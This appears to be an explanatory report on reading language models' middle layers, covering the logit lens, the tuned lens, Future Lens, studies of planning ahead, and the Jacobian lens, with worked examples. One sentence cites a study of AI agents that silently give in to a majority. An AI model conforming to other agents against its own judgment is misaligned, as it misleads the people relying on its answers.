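# What middle-layer readouts of language models show: the next few tokens or concepts further ahead

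## What a readout from a middle layer is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It does this in a series of layers, often several dozen, and only the last layer produces the prediction. To get a readout from a middle layer, researchers take the vector of numbers the model holds there and convert it into a ranked list of words. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

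The lists are often readable, but it is harder to say what the words on them represent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave one of them the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Its 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the model answered "8" and "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the output. Other words on such lists look like early predictions of the next word, or of words slightly later in the text. If they were all early predictions of the next word, a readout would reveal little that an observer could not learn by waiting for the model to write it.

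### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each input token has a position, which this report calls $t$.

At every position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. In GPT-J-6B, the 28-layer model that Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, studied, the vector has 4,096 entries. It starts out encoding little more than the identity of the token at that position. Each layer then reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update back:

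$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{update}_\ell$$

The state after layer $\ell$ is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the updates from every layer so far. Each update has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms what is already at the position. A position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions.

After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The final state at position $t$ gives the scores for token $t+1$. In Pal and colleagues' example, "Madison Square Garden is located in", the final state at "in" gives "New" the highest score. To get "York", the model appends "New" to the input and runs again.

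This happens at every position of the input, not just the last. Lincroft and colleagues found that this confused the philosophy graduate students in their first workshop, understandably, since a chat window shows only the finished reply. The point matters because researchers can take a readout at any position of a text, including positions where the text already contains the next token.

Middle and final states also differ in how the model uses them. Only the unembedding uses the final state at position $t$, so that state affects only the scores for token $t+1$. The layers above a middle-layer state use it to compute those same scores, but attention at later positions can also draw on it. A middle state could therefore usefully hold information that has no bearing on the next token. Whether it does, and whether a ranked list of tokens would reveal that information, are empirical questions.

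### The logit lens

The oldest and simplest readout is the logit lens ("logit" is the technical name for a score before the softmax). It applies the model's own output step to a middle layer:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model performs before its final unembedding. The output step can be applied at any layer because the residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer (*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, 2026). Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the model's real output comes from unembedding the sum of $h_\ell$ and all the updates that later layers add. The logit lens sets those updates to zero.

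The readout is the list of tokens sorted by score. Its first $k$ entries are the top-$k$ list, and a token's rank is its position in the full list, with rank 1 for the highest score. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, counts a word as present if it reaches the top 100. The vocabularies have 128,256 to 262,144 tokens, so the top 100 is less than a tenth of one percent of them. The study also subtracts the rate at which a control word reaches the top 100. Some tokens appear in readouts of almost anything, and without a control a researcher can mistake them for findings.

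In 2020, a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens and applied it to OpenAI's GPT-2. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, words of roughly the right part of speech or register. Later layers gave better guesses, and the last layers mostly refined them. After "an aut", in a passage about language models, a middle layer ranked "oreceptor" first, but the final output was "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens first gave "million"; the final output was a comma, and the true continuation was "billion". In most cases, the final top token already ranked high by the middle of the network. The input tokens almost disappeared from the top ranks after the first layer.

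Those observations suggested that successive layers refine a single prediction, which is still the natural first interpretation of any readout. One of nostalgebraist's examples doesn't fit this interpretation well. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. The readout alone doesn't show whether attention copied the word late from the earlier position or the state held it sooner in a form that the lens could not decode.

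The second possibility concerns the method's assumption that all layers use the same coordinates, so that a direction that stands for "plasma" at the last layer also stands for it at layer 12. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer, compensate for the rotation at the next one, and produce identical text while the logit lens returned meaningless tokens. Such rotations are unlikely because each layer only adds to what is there, but this does not rule out a gradual drift in the coordinates.

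Belrose and colleagues found considerable drift. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, its top token was often the *input* token in more than half the layers, the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2. They also measured how far the lens favours some tokens overall, compared with the model's final output. This bias was 4 or 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, but only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) goes further, arguing that the residual stream reaches token coordinates only in the last few layers. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, say that in their experience the logit lens degrades in earlier layers but still captures much of what better methods find. Two of those methods try to correct the mismatch. The tuned lens uses a trained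 correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses one computed from each layer's average effect on the final layer.

Even with the right coordinates, the top-ranked tokens can mislead. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) read out the state at the last token of "The hot dog was" and of "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the middle layers, both prompts gave the same filler words, "not", "more" and "made". Tuomi then subtracted one state from the other before unembedding, which cancels whatever the two have in common. From layer 8 onwards, the difference gave "fried", "crispy" and "delicious". The state already contained the food content, but it ranked below the top 20 tokens.

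### Three kinds of content

A token can appear on a list for different reasons. The definitions below depend on horizon, which is how many tokens ahead of the position being read the content refers to.

- Next-token content is information about the token at $t+1$. Its horizon is 1.
- Later-token content is information about a particular token at a particular place, $t+2$ or beyond. "York", decoded from the state at "in" before the model has written "New", has a horizon of 2.
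- Concept content is a concept that the model represents and could put into words, tied to no particular place in the coming text. It has no horizon, and the model may never say it.

"Concept" here follows Barez and colleagues, for whom it is a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across different contexts.

The same word could be any of these. For example, in the made-up prompt "Her throat still hurt on Friday, so Ana called the", a middle-layer readout at the final "the" might have "doctor" at rank 3.

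| The model goes on to write | Place of "doctor" | Suggested reading |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | $t+1$ | next-token content |
| "family doctor" | $t+2$ | later-token content |
| "clinic", with no doctor mentioned | nowhere | concept content |

The text that follows suggests how to interpret a readout but cannot prove that interpretation. A model assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens, so a word in the readout can be a candidate for the next token even if it never appears in the text. "Doctor" may have been an early candidate that "clinic" replaced, as a comma replaced "million" in GPT-2.

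A better test is to read the state one position earlier, at "called". The next token there is almost certainly "the", so a high rank for "doctor" is very unlikely to be a draft of the next token. It could still be later-token content or concept content. To separate these, we can change the ending so that "doctor" no longer has a place in it, as in "so Ana rang and asked for an appointment on", where a day of the week must follow. If "doctor" keeps its rank at "on", it is not a prediction of one of the next few words, and concept content is the better explanation. A later-token forecast should depend on distance. A predictor trained on the token two places ahead should recover "doctor" from the state at "called", while one trained on the token three places ahead should mostly recover something else.

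Tuomi ran the first test on Phi-2, using "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". The model predicts "is" after both, so subtracting one state at "Japan" from the other removes the shared next-token content. At layer 28, this left "currencies", "denomination" and "pegged" on the currency side, and "location", "capitals", "city" and some fragments on the capital side. One token later, at "is", the two predictions differ, and the same subtraction gave "yen", "dollar" and "yuan" against "Tokyo", "London" and "Paris". The words at "Japan" name the relation that the model will need to find "yen" or "Tokyo", and do not look like a forecast of those tokens themselves. That makes them concept content under the definitions above. This is only one pair in a small model, and Tuomi says that the published cases are the most illustrative of several hundred. In a control with five networks that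 differed only in their random starting values, the same distinction came out as almost entirely different tokens, so the particular words deserve less weight than the split between them.

A middle-layer state can contain information about a later token even if the model didn't compute that information for later use. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at position $t$ because it will help at later positions. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help predict the next token also happen to carry information about later ones. Its experiments with GPT-2 favoured breadcrumbs, but it found more pre-caching in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested this in Google's Gemma 2 by fitting linear maps from one state to tokens up to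 five places further ahead. The more a feature looked like pre-caching, the less those maps relied on it. This is decent evidence for breadcrumbs, but it covers only information that a linear map can extract.

How far ahead the content reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before the first output token contains about each token that follows. On strings from a formal grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens and declined steadily with distance. On path-finding problems, where an early mistake makes the answer wrong, it stayed comparatively high for tokens further out. A short horizon found on ordinary prose therefore may not hold for tasks where looking ahead helps.

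Concept content can be a forecast of what the text will discuss or an intermediate result. In the story about Ana, "doctor" is a forecast that the text will turn to medical matters, whether or not the word itself appears. An intermediate result is something the model works out on the way to its present answer and doesn't need to say, such as "spider" as a step between spinning webs and the number of legs. Arithmetic gives an even clearer example. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" the Anthropic team's readouts from Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and only 49 appeared in the answer. This fits the description in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* of the computation as a graph whose nodes are concepts, which the model combines into more refined ones.

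One can check a forecast of the subject against the text that follows. An intermediate result is a claim about the current computation, so to check it, one alters that result and sees whether the answer changes.

Some readouts are hard to classify as later tokens or concepts. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the second line of a couplet, its readout included "fight", which became the rhyme. The word belonged at the end of the line, but how many tokens would come first was not yet settled. It counts here as later-token content because it was tied to a position. While the same model counted to five, its readouts included "halfway" and "done", which it never wrote. Those are concept content, but the readouts don't show whether the model used them for anything.

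### What a list of tokens leaves out

Every readout of this type gives single tokens. Barez and colleagues use the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If only "photo" shows up, nobody can tell whether the state concerns photoperiodism, photography or something else. *Silent Dissent* searches for the first token of each content word, which leaves the same ambiguity. Barez and colleagues also explicitly allow that some concepts may be units of information that a network reuses across contexts but that people have no name for. A vocabulary readout will miss these or show them as several loosely related tokens.

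Weak content goes missing too, for a reason that is purely statistical. With tens of thousands of tokens to compare against, any vector will match some of them fairly well by accident, and real content has to beat the best accidental match. Tuomi gives the threshold as

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $d$ the number of entries in the vector, and $f^*$ the share of the vector's squared length that must point along the token's direction. For GPT-J-6B, with $V = 50{,}400$ and $d = 4{,}096$, it works out at about 0.56 percent. That is a low bar, but a state that carries hundreds of things at once can hold many of them below it. A word's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent from the state.

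A token's presence on the list is also limited evidence, because the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues write that decoded tokens represent at most information that one can recover from the state, and Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers can overwrite a token that tops the list at layer 10. The Anthropic team demonstrated the problem directly by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in an unnamed language, such as Spanish, with four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway. The language's name appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model's state, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the author.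 But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. Results were nearly uniform across eight passages, with the swap changing the answers to the first two tasks and leaving the other two largely unaffected.

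## Readouts of the next token and of particular later tokens

The simplest explanation of a middle-layer readout is that it lists early candidates for the next token. On this short-horizon view, the "spider" that appeared before the answer "8" was a candidate for that answer, which later layers replaced. The view rests on the premises that training rewards a language model for predicting the next token and that readouts get closer to the final prediction with each layer. If both are true, it seems to follow that a middle layer holds an unfinished prediction and that the readout shows it.

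Training minimizes the loss, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss doesn't directly reward representing a concept or looking ahead, so doing either can lower the loss only by improving next-token predictions somewhere.

The early GPT-2 readouts support the second premise, and so does a small, more recent study of the same model. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, applied the logit lens to a sentence about the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The right next token typically appeared around the middle layers, and later layers raised its probability. In a second experiment, a model had to answer questions from a set of documents. The right answer again became the top-ranked token in the middle or later layers. It took more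 layers to settle in the top rank when the relevant document was in the middle of the input.

Even so, the premises don't fully support the conclusion. A state whose readout approaches the final answer contains a prediction, but it may contain much else. Kongmanee concedes that middle layers may do more than predict the next token and that the logit lens could miss the rest. The first premise is also incomplete, because training adds up the losses at all positions. A computation that doesn't help predict the token at $t+1$ can still lower the total loss if later positions use it.

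### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues measures the convergence more reliably than the logit lens does. It corrects for the drift in coordinates by passing each layer's state through a trained map before the unembedding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ re-expresses the state in the final layer's coordinates. The constant vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the updates that the logit lens sets to zero. (A matrix multiplication plus a constant is an "affine" map.) Every layer has its own map, which starts out changing nothing, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training then adjusts the map to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final next-token distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_\ell$:

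$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when the lens gives too little probability to tokens that are likely under the model. The model stays frozen. The target is the model's output rather than the token that came next in the text, so training does not reward the lens for learning things that the model has not learned. Training took only 250 steps, each on about 262,000 tokens.

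Belrose and colleagues tested the lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its predictions were better than the logit lens's throughout and tended to improve smoothly with depth. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave plausible words even in the earlier layers, where the logit lens had failed. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B did about as well on the chat model Vicuna 13B as one trained on Vicuna itself.

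A trained map might make its own predictions using information in the state that the model ignores. To check, the team found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model's states. This also tended to have a disproportionately large effect on the model's own output, so the lens mostly draws on information that the model uses.

This is good evidence that middle layers contain a usable prediction of the next token. It can't show that they contain nothing else, because the training objective determines what the lens displays. Suppose that the final layer gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and "spider" almost none. A lens that divides the 0.9 equally between "8" and "spider" has a divergence of

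$$0.9 \times \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.45} = 0.9 \text{ bits}$$

while a lens that puts it all on "8" has a divergence of zero. Training thus penalises the lens for showing "spider", even if the model is using that concept at that very moment. One map has to serve all kinds of text, so it can't learn the right answer to every riddle, and an unspoken word may survive on the list when the map has no general way to convert it. But whenever the map can turn an intermediate step into the output that usually follows from it, training will favour doing so.

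The smooth convergence of tuned-lens readouts is therefore weaker evidence for the short-horizon view than it appears. The lens works only if the states contain information about the next token, but its readouts would look much the same whether or not the states also held concepts the model had not expressed. The logit lens does not correct for differences between middle-layer and final-layer representations, but it is also not trained to match the model's next-token predictions, so it is better than the tuned lens for finding words that the model does not go on to write.

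### English words on the way to another language

The best-known examples are English words in the middle-layer readouts of models that are writing another language. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90 percent English. They chose the logit lens because the tuned lens would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

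The researchers needed words that clearly belonged to one language, so they searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations and found 139. A typical prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur". The next token should be "花" ("flower"). The researchers applied the logit lens to every layer at the last position of the prompt and tracked the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation.

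Neither word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese from layer 71. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did all three models when they had to fill a gap in a sentence. Tests in German, French and Russian gave consistent results. English was less dominant in the middle layers when the model only had to repeat a word. In the Chinese version of that task, the correct word rose alongside the English one.

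The "flower" result is compatible with the short-horizon view, since "flower" could be a draft of the next token with the right meaning but in the wrong language. Each prompt had only one correct next word, so the experiment can't separate the concept of a flower from a prediction about position $t+1$. But the result counts against the stricter claim that every word on the list is a token the model might write at that position, because nothing in the prompt calls for English.

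Wendler and colleagues also examined the states without decoding them, using a quantity they called token energy. It measures how closely a state lines up with the token directions in the unembedding, relative to how closely those directions line up with one another. In the 70-billion-parameter model, token energy stayed around 20 percent until layer 70, then rose to 30 percent as Chinese became dominant. Much of what the middle states held therefore had little effect on next-token scores. The team suggests that the middle layers work with concepts, and that the concept of a flower lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because the model was trained on so much English. This fits the measurements, though the team says it has a limited understanding of how this concept space is organised.

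*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examined full sentences rather than single-word answers. It had four newer models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit-lens readouts. In a French sentence about a boat, Llama-3.1-70B's readouts for "eau", "lac" and "soleil" included "water", "lake" and "sun", but its readouts for the grammatical words "du" and "le" included no English equivalents. In general, English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but rarely for prepositions, articles and conjunctions in Llama and in Aya-23-35B, a model designed for many languages.

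"Sun" comes before "soleil" in the readouts, but "the" does not come before "le". This is evidence against the idea that the middle layers draft the text in English and translate it at the end, because an English draft should include "the" as well. It fits better with the idea that these layers represent what the sentence is about and that grammatical words are chosen separately.

The share of words that passed through English also varied with the model. The shares for Mandarin, where no word is spelled the same as an English one, were as follows.

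| Model | Languages in training | Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The order suggests that the English words reflect the training data more than anything essential about how language models work. With only four models, the association is loose, and Schut and colleagues note that it doesn't explain why Mixtral and Llama differ in French and German, since both models were trained on large amounts of text in those languages.

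They also tested whether the model uses the English-like content. They built steering vectors by subtracting one state from another, such as the state for "hate" from the state for "love". Adding such a vector to the residual stream pushes the text towards a topic. The test covered 72 target words, and a trial counted as a success if the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. Vectors built from English text generally worked better than vectors built from text in the desired output language. Because the target word could appear anywhere in the sentence, the vector seems to carry a topic rather than a prediction for one position, which makes it concept content by the definitions used here.

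In one of Schut and colleagues' examples, a readout may have anticipated a particular later token. When Llama-3.1-70B continued the Dutch prompt "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"), "growing" appeared in its readouts several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", a Dutch verb for growing. Schut and colleagues suggest that the model may plan words in advance in English. But "telen" in the prompt also means "to grow", so the readout may reflect that word instead. Showing that a state contains a particular later token requires testing many positions and comparing the results with a baseline.

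### Future Lens: tokens two to four places ahead

Pal and colleagues asked how well a single state from GPT-J-6B predicts the tokens the model will write two, three and four places later. In the Madison Square Garden example, they took the state at "in", where the next token is "New", and tried to predict "York" and "City" from it.

Their simplest method is a linear map, trained separately for each layer and each number of tokens ahead. It takes the state at position $t$ and predicts the final-layer state at the position that produces the later token. The model's own unembedding then turns the predicted state into a list of tokens. A variant maps the state at $t$ directly to a score for each vocabulary token. The tuned lens is much like the first method, but for the current position.

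A linear map may be too simple to recover everything that GPT-J's own layers can. The second approach therefore uses the model itself as the decoder:

1. Run GPT-J on the original text and copy the state at "in" at one layer.
2. Run GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, and at the same layer replace the state at the last position with the copy.
3. Let the remaining layers run and see whether the model produces "New".
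4. Append "New" to the prompt and see whether the model goes on to "York".

One version uses a fixed phrase as the unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The other uses a learned prompt made of ten vectors that stand in for words. Training adjusts these vectors to make the model's predictions after the transplant match its predictions in the original text. Each layer gets its own learned prompt, and GPT-J's weights stay fixed.

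The linear maps learned from 100,000 token positions in the Pile, the collection of text on which GPT-J was trained, and the learned prompts from 10,000 of them. The test used another 1,000. An answer counts as correct if it matches the token that GPT-J itself ranks first at that place. The best layer for each method gave these accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 3 | Horizon 4 |
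|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to a final-layer state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to token scores | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

The main result is the learned prompt's score of 48.4 percent at horizon 2. That is more than double the 20.1 percent that a bigram baseline scored, which Pal and colleagues built by counting which token most often follows which in 900,000 documents. Both linear maps also beat the baseline.

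When the two prompt methods predict "York", the model has already received "New" as input. At horizon 4 it has received three correct tokens, which make the next one easier to predict even without the transplanted state. This is probably why the fixed prompt's accuracy rises with distance, from 20.8 to 36.5 percent, and why the learned prompt's accuracy recovers at horizon 4. The linear maps use only the original state, so their steady fall in accuracy, from about 29 to about 16 percent, is a cleaner measure of how quickly the easily decoded information fades.

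The learned prompt's lead over the fixed prompt also falls, from 27.6 points at horizon 2 to 13.7 and then 10.4. Some of that lead may come from the prompt itself, because training could also have made it better for predicting text in general. Transplanting a state from another text into the learned prompt would measure how much.

GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly at every test position. This explains the near-perfect scores at horizon 1 and probably makes the longer horizons easier too, since correct predictions are more common in predictable text.

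#### The best layers for later tokens

The learned prompt recovered the token at horizon 2 best from layer 14, halfway through the network, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. One would expect this pattern if middle states held information for later positions that the final layers dropped in favour of the next token.

Part of the mid-layer peak comes from the method, however. Later positions can read the transplanted state only through attention in the layers above it. A state transplanted at layer 14 has half the network left to affect the prediction of "York", while one transplanted at the last layer has none. Accuracy at horizon 2 would therefore fall towards the last layer even if the late states still contained "York". The result shows that layer 14 contains information about later tokens in a form that GPT-J's own layers can use, but it is weaker evidence about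 how much of that information remains at layer 26.

The team also used the learned prompts to build a display of the four tokens that the state at each layer and position appears to predict. For the input "Marty McFly from", the display showed places such as "Australia" and "Boston" in the early layers at "from". At layer 25 it showed "Back to the Future", the film whose main character is McFly.

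#### How much comes from fixed phrases

"New York" is an easy case because "York" is nearly the only plausible word after "New" in a sentence about Madison Square Garden. If most successes were like this, the method would mainly show that GPT-J had memorised common names.

Pal and colleagues scored multi-token names separately. Accuracy on them was 44, 42 and 37 percent at horizons 2, 3 and 4, no better than on the test set as a whole, so names like "New York" don't account for the result. As a rough estimate from the bigram baseline, familiar token pairs explain fewer than half of the successes at horizon 2.

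Other predictable text probably contributes a good deal to this accuracy. The learned prompt got the token after GPT-J's next token right 26 percent of the time when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30 percent, and 95 percent of the time when that probability was above 90 percent. A model assigns such high probabilities mostly in stock phrases, repeated passages and the remaining pieces of long words, where the context nearly determines the next few tokens. Future Lens thus works best where a reader could also have guessed what was coming.

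The study tested only GPT-J, a model from 2021, and no horizon beyond four tokens. Its 48 percent figure is outdated as an estimate of what current models contain. The more durable finding is that a single middle-layer state can contain information about particular tokens beyond the next one, which would be unexpected under a strict version of the short-horizon view.

### Preparation or by-product

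The short-horizon view can still plausibly explain the Future Lens results. To predict "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model has to work out that the place is New York City, which also determines "York". A readout could therefore recover the later token even if the model computed that information only to predict the next one. This is the breadcrumbs explanation. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model deliberately prepares for later positions.

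*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* tests the two by changing how models learn. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's parameters as used at position $i$. All positions share the same parameters, so the gradient that updates them is a sum over pairs of positions:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \geq i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's prediction of its own next token. The terms with $j > i$ reward computation at position $i$ for reducing errors at later positions. Ordinary training includes these later-position terms, and they complicate the first premise of the short-horizon view.

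"Myopic" training stops errors at later positions from influencing how the model learns to compute earlier states, though later positions can still read those states. A myopic model can leave breadcrumbs, features that help predict the next token and also happen to help with later ones. But training doesn't reward it for pre-caching, which means computing features that help only with later tokens. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, therefore measures how much pre-caching reduces loss.

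#### A task that requires preparation

The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparation clearly pays. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a signal that says which of two outputs to give. With probability $p$ the correct output is

$$y_n = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-k})$$

and otherwise it is simply $x_n$. The value $\sin(10\,x_n)$ is of no use at position $n$, but any of the next ten positions may need it. A two-layer model can do well by computing the sine at every position in the first layer and adding up the earlier ones in the second.

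Ordinary training produced something close to this solution. After the first layer, the state at each position contained that position's sine but not those of earlier positions. After the second layer, it contained the earlier ones too. This happened even with $p = 0.01$, where about 90 percent of the sines are never needed. At that value of $p$, the loss was 0.096 for the ordinary model and 1.10 for the myopic one, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

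So next-token training doesn't guarantee that each state holds only information for predicting its own next token; some states can hold information irrelevant to that prediction. This result doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary language, where information useful for predicting one word is usually useful for the next as well.

#### GPT-2 and larger models

For its language experiments, the same study trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million short sequences. The comparison includes a model with no access to earlier positions, to show how much context helps.

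| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model's loss is 0.12 higher than the ordinary model's (the myopia gap), while removing all context raises the loss by 2.05. The myopic model therefore keeps about 94 percent of the benefit of context without learning to prepare for later tokens. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next token, but fell behind as the context grew.

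The gap could be small even if a model devoted much of its capacity to later tokens, as long as this hurt its present predictions about as much as it helped later ones. To check, the researchers trained another GPT-2 that read its past states from the frozen ordinary model and had only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which was 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model was apparently giving up very little present accuracy to prepare for later tokens.

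GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the finding that it barely plans ahead describes an older generation of models. The study also tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the myopia gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. These models started from their published weights, which came from ordinary training, and then had further ordinary or myopic training on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. The gap may therefore partly reflect how well a model adapts to a new training method, and such short sequences leave little room for planning across paragraphs.

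If larger models prepare more, as the trend suggests, a finding that small models hold little besides next-token information and its by-products may not apply to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But 2.8 billion parameters is far below that scale, and the trend alone doesn't show how much of a current model's middle-layer content is preparation.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* compared models trained to predict only the next token with models trained to predict several tokens at once. Both kinds of model showed the long horizon on the path-finding task, so a task that penalizes early mistakes can evidently produce a long horizon even under ordinary next-token training.

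### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is an example of such a task. The last word of a line has to rhyme and make sense after the words before it, so a model that chose the rhyme only at the end of the line would often be left with no word that does both.

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model's features, which are recurring patterns in its activity that a separately trained network picks out. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

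They then changed those features to see what the model would write. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they replaced it with "green", the line ended in "green". In each case the earlier words of the line also changed to suit the new ending, so the planned word affected more than the rhyme.

This is hard to explain as breadcrumbs, because the word "rabbit" is little help in predicting "His", the token after the line break. The content belongs to a particular place several tokens ahead, and changing it changes what the model writes before that place. This is one example in one model, now an old one, but it shows a kind of later-token content that Future Lens did not look for, where the token is further ahead and the words before it are not yet settled. The "fight" couplet in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a more recent case.

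A next-token readout is poorly suited to finding such a plan. At the line break, the tuned lens's training objective favours "His" over "rabbit". A linear map in the style of Future Lens predicts the token at a fixed distance, but the model may reach its rhyme after six tokens or after ten. To find such words, a readout needs to account for effects on all later positions.

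## The Jacobian lens: words the model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes those effects into account. It measures how a middle-layer state changes the model's output at the current position and at every later one, and ranks words by the average size of that effect. Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens needs a sample of ordinary text, but no labelled examples and no training to match the model's output.

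### From a small change to a list of words

A derivative is the amount by which an output changes per unit of a very small change in an input. A state has thousands of entries, so its derivatives fill a table called the Jacobian matrix. The table has a column for each entry of the middle-layer state and a row for each entry of the final state. In principle, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and take the state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$.
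2. Change one entry of that state very slightly and let the remaining layers run.
3. Record how much each entry of the final-layer state changes, at position $t$ and at every later position. Earlier positions can't change.
4. Repeat for every entry. This gives a full matrix for each pair of a source position $t$ and a target position $t'$.
5. Average the matrices over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text.

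In symbols, let $D_{t \to t'}$ be the matrix for one pair of positions and $N$ the number of pairs in all the prompts together:

$$D_{t \to t'} = \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}, \qquad J_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{prompts}} \; \sum_{t} \; \sum_{t' \geq t} D_{t \to t'}$$

The result is one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above it. To read a state, researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output step:

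$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The effects are "first-order", meaning the method assumes that doubling a change doubles its effect. This holds for tiny changes but not large ones, so $J_\ell$ approximates what the later layers do.

Changing entries one at a time would be slow, so the code instead runs the calculation backwards from the final layer. Each backward pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer at once. A model with 4,096 entries per state still needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, but the matrix only has to be computed once.

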